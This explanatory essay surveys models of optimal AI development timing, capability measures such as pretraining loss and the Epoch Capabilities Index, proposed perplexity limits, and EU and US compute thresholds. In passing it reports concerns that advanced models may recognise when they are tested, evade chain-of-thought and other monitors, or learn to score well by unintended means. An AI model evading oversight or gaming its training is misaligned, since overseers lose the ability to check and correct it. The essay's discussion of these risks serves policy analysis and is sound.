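When disaster strikes, a sector using the new technology is unable to switch back with probability *η*. It then suffers damage of *d* times *Q*<sub>N</sub> every year. Let *ρ* be the discount rate, the rate at which future benefits count for less. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well and the damage is at least as large as its output, a sector should adopt it when

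*Q*<sub>N</sub> − *Q*<sub>O</sub> > *μλη*[*Q*<sub>O</sub>/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>O</sub>) + (*d* − 1)*Q*<sub>N</sub>/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>N</sub>)]

The left side is the immediate gain from switching. The right side is the expected loss from being trapped, which is the output the old technology would have produced plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output. Sectors where the damage would be small should adopt first.

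In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, *μ* starts at 20%. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If nothing goes wrong, *μ* falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

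In this model, a more capable technology should spread more slowly because it also does more damage, and because a short delay loses little value when the technology's benefits grow almost as fast as the discount rate reduces them. The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the new technology's output. The model also requires *g*<sub>N</sub> to be lower than *ρ*, which is 4% in the example, so it cannot represent the 10% growth that Jones considers.

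The model gives only limited support for slowing AI development. It assumes that the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so the model covers when to adopt AI, not how fast to build it. It also assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, even without using the technology. If they learned mainly through use, delaying adoption would also delay the evidence. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that learning through use could justify experiments in a few sectors.

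### Bostrom's case for a short delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. These people have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately, with a risk *x* of killing everyone, would lengthen their lives on average if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, that is, if *x* is below 97%.

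That calculation compares launching now with never launching. If safety research continues, waiting may be better than either. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> = 1/40 be the yearly death rate before launch, *m*<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400 the rate afterwards, *p*<sub>0</sub> the initial risk of catastrophe and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it. The best time to launch is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

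or immediately, if this is negative. Equivalently, society should launch once the risk has fallen to (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*). The formula gives these waits:

| Reduction in risk each year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
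| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The longest waits make sense when safety work proceeds at an intermediate speed. Very fast work is soon finished, and waiting for work that achieves almost nothing only lets more people die of other causes.

These answers can change abruptly when other factors are added. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait under the formula is zero. If future years of life are discounted at 3% a year, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after launch is also twice as good as life now, the best wait returns to zero. Bostrom says that such factors rarely overturn the general pattern of modest delays, but a government would need an answer for its own case.

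Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the actual system and work with its help. He therefore favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares an early period of safety research with a later one of the same length. Early research protects people for longer, but its findings may become outdated as models improve. Postponing the research is better only if stronger models make it more productive and the earlier findings would have lost their value. Even then, postponing can be a mistake if it leaves too much risk in the meantime. Bostrom's advice therefore depends partly on how well safety techniques carry over from one generation of models to the next.

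When tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, Bostrom replaces the fixed launch date with a policy of launching sooner after repeated passes and continuing to wait after failures. In his example, the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, safety work has reduced the average risk from 50% to 40%. Passing that test lowers the estimated risk to about 24%, and failing it raises the estimate to about 64%.

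Such a policy works only if someone can delay the launch. Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic who writes in a personal capacity, therefore wants governments and companies to build the means of slowing down before they know whether they will need them. Preparing takes resources now but, like waiting to learn, it keeps open a choice that might otherwise disappear before the evidence arrives.

### Why the models disagree

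Much of the disagreement is about how much harm waiting does. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of the people he counts die in each year of delay, and a successful launch would save most of them. Someone who cared only about humanity's long-term survival would instead count the extinction risk from other sources. Suppose that risk is 0.1% a year and successful AI would remove it. If AI risk starts at 50% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year, humanity's chance of survival is highest with a wait of about 38 years, compared with an optimal wait of 9.4 years in Bostrom's model.

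Bostrom acknowledges that he set this impersonal view aside. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic objected that readers would not realise how much the conclusion depends on the assumptions, and that public decisions should not be based on counting only existing people. Someone replied that governments usually take an even narrower view, since they give little weight to people in other countries. That describes governments fairly, but it doesn't show that they are right. The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects Bostrom's position more strongly. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls AI accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

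Caring more about the future does not always favour caution, though. In Jones's second model with infinite consumption and *γ* = 2, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not improve health. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too. The size of the medical benefit matters at least as much as the discount rate, and nobody yet knows whether superintelligence would extend lives to 200 years, to 1,400 or hardly at all.

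The models also differ on whether and how people learn. In Jones's model, nobody learns. In Acemoglu and Lensman's, people learn simply by waiting, and in Bostrom's they learn by working on safety and running tests. By Bostrom's reasoning, even a pause as long as his formula recommends may achieve little if researchers cannot study advanced AI systems during it.

People would also choose different stopping points. Bostrom notes that people who are old or ill have more reason to want an early launch, because they may not live to see a later one. In Jones's model, poorer people should accept more risk than richer ones, since extra consumption is worth more to them. Even if everyone agreed on the probabilities, a government would have to decide whose interests to put first.

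### Why competitors stop too late

Private developers have a further reason to take more risk than society would want, and competition makes this problem worse. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even higher risks.

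*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *k*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity.

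Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*k*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so the expected gain is *εse*/*k*. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if it wins, which is *ε*/*n*. The teams have no reason to change their safety levels when the gain equals the cost:

*s* = *k*/(*en*)

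or *s* = 1 if this comes to more than 1. With *k* = 1 and the greatest enmity, *e* = 1, two teams each choose *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity falls by half, the risk falls to zero for two teams and to 60% for five.

If all the teams agreed to full safety, each would still have the same chance of winning and there would be no disaster. Each team cuts its precautions only to get ahead of the others, but nobody gains an advantage because they all do it. Knowing one another's capability can make the risk worse. For two teams with *k* = 1 and *e* = 1, it raises the risk from 50% to 67%, because the leading team can see how close its rival is and cuts its precautions to stay ahead. The model does not examine what happens when teams can check one another's precautions, so this result is not a reason for governments to keep safety information secret.

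Carlsmith argues that racing may not be the only stable outcome. Suppose that the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, it makes sense to rush too. But if the rival is holding back, rushing raises your risk of extinction from 10% to 50%. Holding back is then the better choice if surviving in a shared world is worth more than five-ninths as much to you as surviving in one you lead. This is a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best to cooperate if it expects the other to. Such expectations are fragile, however, and Carlsmith warns that a country whose leaders think the danger is imaginary may rush whatever the others do.

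### The missing risk numbers

A government cannot use any of these models to find out how dangerous AI is. Jones describes his risks of 1% and 2% as "completely made up", yet the choice between them determines whether society runs the AI for 40 years or never starts. Acemoglu and Lensman take the median answer of about 10% from a survey of AI experts and double it to cover lesser disasters. Bostrom tries risks from 1% to 99%.

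Going years without a catastrophe would only slowly show how high the risk is. Suppose someone thinks the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% a month or 0.1% a month. After a year without one, the chance that the higher figure is right has fallen only from 50% to 47%. After five years it is still 37%. This calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, but developers keep replacing the models, and a quiet year with one generation is little evidence about the next.

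Risk assessors could estimate risk by examining companies' models and safeguards. Lifland and colleagues think a limit enforced by independent assessors is the best system in principle. But they admit that such estimates are subjective, so a malicious or incompetent government could more easily misuse the system. Competent assessors might also disagree by much more than the factor of two that reverses Jones's answer.

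Some of the other quantities in the models are easier to study. Researchers can test whether a safety technique developed for one AI model still works on its successor, and how quickly a company can withdraw an AI model after finding a fault. The results would help estimate how much a delay would achieve. They would not give the overall probability of catastrophe, so a government that wants a workable stopping rule will have to tie it to something observable, such as what an AI model can do, and judge how dangerous that is.

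## Capability measures and limits based on them

A regulator can tie a limit to several observable measures. Some test what a finished model can do, while pretraining loss measures only how well a model predicts text. Anthropic has also proposed measures of how companies build their models, such as how much of the research is done by AI. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that all frontier companies accept limits based partly on pretraining loss, and Anthropic published its objections within two weeks.

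### Tests of finished models

On a task that takes a human expert time *t*, the curve behind METR's time horizon puts an AI agent's chance of success at

*P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

where *h* is the agent's time horizon, at which the chance is 50%, and *β* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. In AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the method's creators, the example is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes.

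A regulator would have to decide which success rate matters. If *β* were 1, a model with that horizon would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to about 73 minutes. An attacker who can try many times needs only an occasional success, so a limit aimed at misuse might use a rate of 50% or lower. A limit on unsupervised AI research might use a higher rate, because a single error can ruin a long project.

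The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a wider range of abilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation, builds it by combining scores from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The method estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a steepness *α* for each benchmark. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then

1/(1 + e<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

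so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Many models have taken several of the same benchmarks, which lets Epoch AI place two models on one scale even if they never took the same test. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it scores a model.

Combining benchmarks helps because each one eventually stops being useful. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, a test published in 2020, when the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can get much above 93% without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting the scores.

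According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. The agreement between the two measures is some evidence that the acceleration is real, but researchers choose the tasks for both with current models in mind, and a shared bias in those choices could make both appear to speed up.

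ECI points have no absolute meaning either, so a rise from 130 to 140 may be a larger or smaller real improvement than a rise from 140 to 150. The score also depends on who calculates it. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that Anthropic uses the same method but adds its own internal benchmarks. A reference page titled *Epoch AI* warns that the results are not directly comparable with the public ones. OpenAI's o3, for example, scores 147 on Epoch AI's index and 149 on Anthropic's. A law that set a limit at an ECI score would therefore have to specify the version of the index and the benchmarks it uses.

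### How pretraining loss works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each position in a text, it gives every possible next token a probability. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the average surprise at the tokens that actually came next:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(*x*<sub>i</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>i−1</sub>)

The sum runs over all *N* tokens of a text that the developer kept out of the training data. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The model is given the first three words, and the calculation uses the probability it assigned to "chocolate". A probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, and a probability of 10% adds 2.30. Perplexity is e<sup>*L*</sup>. At a log-perplexity of 0.70 it is about 2, so the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were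 choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In his view, most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to compress a huge body of text. Compressing text is equivalent to predicting it, because an efficient code needs −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits to store a token that the model gave probability *p*. A log-perplexity of 0.99 corresponds to about 1.43 bits per token, and 0.70 to about one bit. Pachocki thinks surprising new capabilities emerge mainly through progress on compression, so a company that tracks compression might get some warning of capabilities it has not yet thought to test for.

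Loss also has practical advantages. A developer can calculate it during a training run, before reinforcement learning and before anyone uses the model, so a limit on loss could take effect much earlier than a test tied to release. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer and the main critic of using loss as a limit, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026).

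However, loss is only loosely connected to ability. Suppose two models answer two questions, each with two possible answers. The first model gives the right answer a probability of 51% both times, and the second gives it 99% on the first question and 49% on the second. The first model favours the right answer both times and has a loss of 0.67. The second gets one question wrong but has a loss of only 0.36, because it gave the right answer to the other such a high probability. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity does not always select the more accurate model. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) describe loss as smooth and predictable but only weakly tied to the abilities that developers care about.

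### OpenAI's figures and the change of pace

Along with the argument, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the figures fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to below 0.8 for the newest models.

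In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. These rates come from two straight lines that METR fitted to the data. If a company's best model has a loss of 0.76 and a limit applies at 0.70, the company would reach the limit in 0.06/0.022 = 2.7 years at the old rate, or 0.06/0.156 = 0.38 years (less than five months) at the new one. Legislators who needed 18 months to write the rule would finish more than a year before the company reached the limit at the old rate, but more than a year after it did at the new rate.

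The faster rate is based on less than ten months of releases, so it could easily change. It might also partly reflect the choice of test. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI concedes that its test set is small. Recent models also train on more code, which would raise their scores on code more than their general ability.

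Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, described below, provides some evidence against that last explanation, because switching between code, web pages and miscellaneous text made little difference to the main result. But Ivanov tested other companies' models, and only OpenAI can repeat the test on its own models.

The flat part of OpenAI's curve is at least as important for policy as the steep part. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses, though the comparison is inexact because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens in between. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. A regulator watching only loss would have seen little change in the years when reasoning models appeared and METR's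 time horizon was doubling every seven months or faster.

### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He also expects that models at that level will more often recognise when they are being tested, and that current methods of checking their behaviour will work less well. One such method is the chain-of-thought monitor, a program that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

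He therefore wants developers to adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Each company would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Companies would then agree on the next limit and milestone. They would also agree on how to test models near a limit and how to look for weaknesses in one another's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

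Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they proposed successive limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

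The proposals leave out much of what they would need to work as rules. Pachocki names a range where he expects new capabilities but does not say that the first limit should fall within it. Altman and Brockman don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke its promise.

It may also be hard to know when a company has met a milestone. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that researchers are unlikely to find a way soon. If that is right, companies would have to either stop for much longer than they expected or accept weaker evidence than they had promised. An agreement written before any company reaches the limit would at least set the standard while companies have less to gain from lowering it.

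### Similar loss, different capability

Kaplan's reply of 4 December gave OpenAI's models scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI and compared these with their losses. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
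| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly identical losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140.

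In Kaplan's view, loss gives a lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound. A model with low loss is at least fairly capable, but reinforcement learning may have made a model with higher loss more capable than its loss indicates.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Anthropic's argument that a cap on loss would also give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, because they could not improve pretraining. Reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems, such as models learning to score well by means their developers did not want. The cap could therefore lead companies to build models that are about as capable as before but harder to trust.

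How much a cap on loss would slow progress depends on how fast models improve at a fixed loss. Ivanov estimated this from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted an equation that predicts a model's ECI score from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the result carries over to the frontier companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

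Halving the speed would still be a large effect, but Ivanov's figure could be wrong in either direction. Companies under a cap would put more effort into reinforcement learning, so progress might fall by less than half. OpenAI got from GPT-4o to o3 in about 11 months with no improvement in loss, which is much faster than 6.9 points a year. But that jump came from a new method, training reasoning models, and companies may not find another as productive. Developers of open-weight models may also learn from stronger closed models, and capping the closed models would leave them less to learn from.

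### Comparing companies and setting the number

Two companies can report different losses for equally good predictions because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each have a total surprise of 700 over the same text. If one company divides the text into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 0.70. If the other uses 1,400 tokens, its loss per token is 0.50. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to a limit.

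The arithmetic is easy to correct by measuring loss per character. If the text has 4,000 characters, both models have a loss of 0.175 per character. In reply to an objection from Davidmanheim, OpenAI staff said such an adjustment would not be hard, and Ivanov made one in his study. The companies would also need to use the same test text. At present each tests its models on its own data, and Kaplan says this means only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared.

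A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows how low loss can go. Even a perfect model could not predict everything in a text, such as a programmer's arbitrary choice of a variable name, so there is a floor that no model's average loss can get below. If the floor for OpenAI's test is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the loss above the floor. If the floor is 0.40, the same step removes 17%. The regulator would see the same change in both cases and could not tell how much room for improvement was left.

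Even if the floor were known, it would still be unclear at what point models become dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of halting AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on Pachocki's scale. Companies can match the capabilities of past models to their losses, but a limit applies to models that do not exist yet. Letting development continue until just before it becomes dangerous requires knowing roughly what happens at 0.70, but a limit meant to slow development now can be set slightly below the best current model without that knowledge.

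AI companies now want their models to score well, and Epoch AI warns that models trained for particular benchmarks can appear more capable than they are. Any capability limit would instead give companies a reason to make their models appear less capable. A company could try to make a model predict the test text badly while keeping nearly all of the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, except by a company that deliberately worsens it on a known dataset. An outside examiner could look for this in the training code and data, or train the model a little more to see whether hidden abilities appear. Even honest companies would raise difficult cases, because a change of training method made for good scientific reasons might make the loss incomparable with earlier figures.

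### Measuring how companies build models

Kaplan supports publishing loss figures but wants any limits to also be based on three other measures. The first is a capability score taken after reinforcement learning, such as the ECI. Companies would also test directly whether models can evade the systems that monitor them, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) had already proposed observing the research process by having companies report how much of their AI research and development AI itself performs, how well people can oversee and intervene in what AI agents do on company systems, and how they allocate their compute. It included a snapshot of all three at Anthropic. The best-known figure is that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development. PyTorchKR's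 *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, puts that figure in its headline.

The 26% measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how fast the work goes. If the part that Claude leads took no time and everything else stayed the same, research would be 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has about doubled in a year, which AP (2026) also reported. The two figures are compatible because AI also speeds up work that people lead, and Claude may lead projects that nobody would otherwise have had time for. But a limit on the AI-led share would not by itself limit the pace. Companies would also need a common definition of "led", since a manager could make an AI-led project count as human-led by approving each step.

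The measure of oversight is closest to Pachocki's milestone because it tracks whether people can still see and stop what AI agents do. A regulator could combine it with the first measure, for example by allowing a larger share of AI-led research only when oversight has kept up. That rule would apply regardless of a model's loss, and it would regulate the process that worries Kaplan most, recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

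Compute allocation can show whether a promised slowdown is real. In August, most of the processors taken from OpenAI's Astra model went to other models, which an observer looking only at Astra would have missed. Compute figures are also harder to dispute than a judgement about who led a project, although companies would still have to agree on which work counts as developing more capable models.

All three measures depend on information that only the company has. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor the figures. It also expects that the figures would change if companies coordinated to slow down, so the September snapshot is better treated as a baseline than as a proposed limit.

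### The AI Futures Project's qualified support

The AI Futures Project, which favours slowing AI development soon, examined a simple version of Pachocki's idea in which companies agree not to train models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) conclude that such an agreement would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing down.

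Their support is qualified partly because a cap might not prevent the outcome they fear most. They think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build still more capable systems despite the cap. They also expect companies to keep discovering better training methods while the cap applies. This would create an overhang that someone could exploit once the cap ended or after stealing the methods.

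Larsen and his colleagues nonetheless think these objections show that the proposal is incomplete rather than harmful. An overhang makes a cap worse than nothing only if faster progress later outweighs the time gained now, and the companies could lift the cap gradually. Companies could also amend a first standard when they found loopholes, and later extend it to work done after pretraining. The main risk is that a weak agreement might take the place of a better one, but the three authors think the benefit of any real standard probably outweighs this risk.

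They are less worried than Pachocki about comparing companies, because a competent third party could prepare a shared test set fairly easily. They are also not very concerned that nobody knows where the floor is, because they think current safety methods and security are already inadequate and companies should slow down now. A reader who thinks today's models are safe enough would have less reason to accept a cap at today's level. The three authors' support depends on a reasonable third party judging compliance, which Pachocki's proposal does not provide for. They would support the cap much more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods.

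## Compute thresholds

A company can roughly estimate a model's training compute before the model exists, unlike its test scores or loss, because the company has to reserve the processors in advance. Several governments have therefore set compute thresholds, numbers of operations above which a model's developer takes on extra duties. The developer may still build the model, whereas the compute ceilings in some proposals for a pause would forbid building it.

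### How developers count operations

For a standard language model, training compute is approximately

*C* ≈ 6*PD*

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training run. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>), or about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and below the 10<sup>26</sup> that American states use.

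The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer this formula for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. For the many newer models that use only some of their parameters on each token, *P* should be the number used. Companies can also estimate compute by multiplying the number of processors by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. In one of the Commission's examples, 200,000 processor-hours at a peak of 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second and 50% utilisation come to about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%, so a company that reports 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP might really be just over the threshold.

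Deciding which compute to count is harder than doing the arithmetic. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private training data. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If the samples are equal in length and the generator is as large as the model being trained, generation takes about 200 operations per parameter for every 60 used in training. The total is then more than four times what 6*PD* gives.

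When counting compute, companies may leave out safety tests, the training of separate models that grade answers, and experiments that help only through "lessons learnt by humans". That last exemption made sense when people ran all the experiments. Read literally, it does not cover an experiment that an AI agent designs and learns from, and frontier companies now run many such experiments.

### Notification in the European Union

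The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk. (The Commission uses a lower figure, 10<sup>23</sup>, as a guide to which models are general-purpose at all.)

The developer must estimate the total training compute before the main pretraining run starts. If the estimate is over the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure and the method behind it. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep tracking the total, since later training could push the model over. A developer whose model qualifies must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with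 fines since 2 August 2026.

A developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite the compute used to train it. The developer must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on its safeguards to make the case, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

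The standard for "most advanced" rises as AI improves, but the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it. A model trained with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would have been near the frontier in 2023. A developer training a model with that much compute now must still notify the Commission, but has a much better chance of convincing it that the model does not present systemic risks.

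According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 that would be about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so a company could use more compute than the systemic-risk threshold on further training without taking on those duties.

### The American thresholds

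The 10<sup>26</sup> threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report to the federal government on models above that level, and set a lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025 (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). State laws kept the main threshold but not the biological one. They cover only models adaptable to a wide range of tasks, so a specialised biology model falls outside them however much compute it used.

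California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model and intends to use that much compute. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a frontier safety framework.

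New York began with a different test, set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act. The act covered models that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million in compute at cloud prices. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model, meaning smaller models trained on its outputs, if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

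New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then replaced it with the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which adopts California's compute and revenue tests almost word for word and drops the distillation clause. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same two tests. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

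| Law | Compute test | Company test | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, open to challenge; the Commission can add smaller models | None | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later modifications | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same as California | January 2027 |
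| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | January 2027, with independent audits from 2028 |

None of the three states copied the EU's two-week notice. California learns about a model mainly from what the developer publishes and from confidential summaries of internal-use risks that large developers send to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In New York, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The law requires the statement to include names, addresses, owners and contacts but not the size of the training run, although the office may ask for more.

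### A first filter or a poor proxy

The best-known case for compute thresholds is Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which argues that training compute is the most suitable first filter available because it rises with capability and risk, developers can calculate it early, and outsiders can check it. Caputo adds that a large pretraining run needs scarce chips and a lot of energy, so a regulator can see who is attempting one, and the burden falls on companies that can afford it. Heim and Koessler wanted crossing the threshold to trigger notification and testing, with the test results determining the safeguards. They did not claim that crossing it shows a model to be dangerous.

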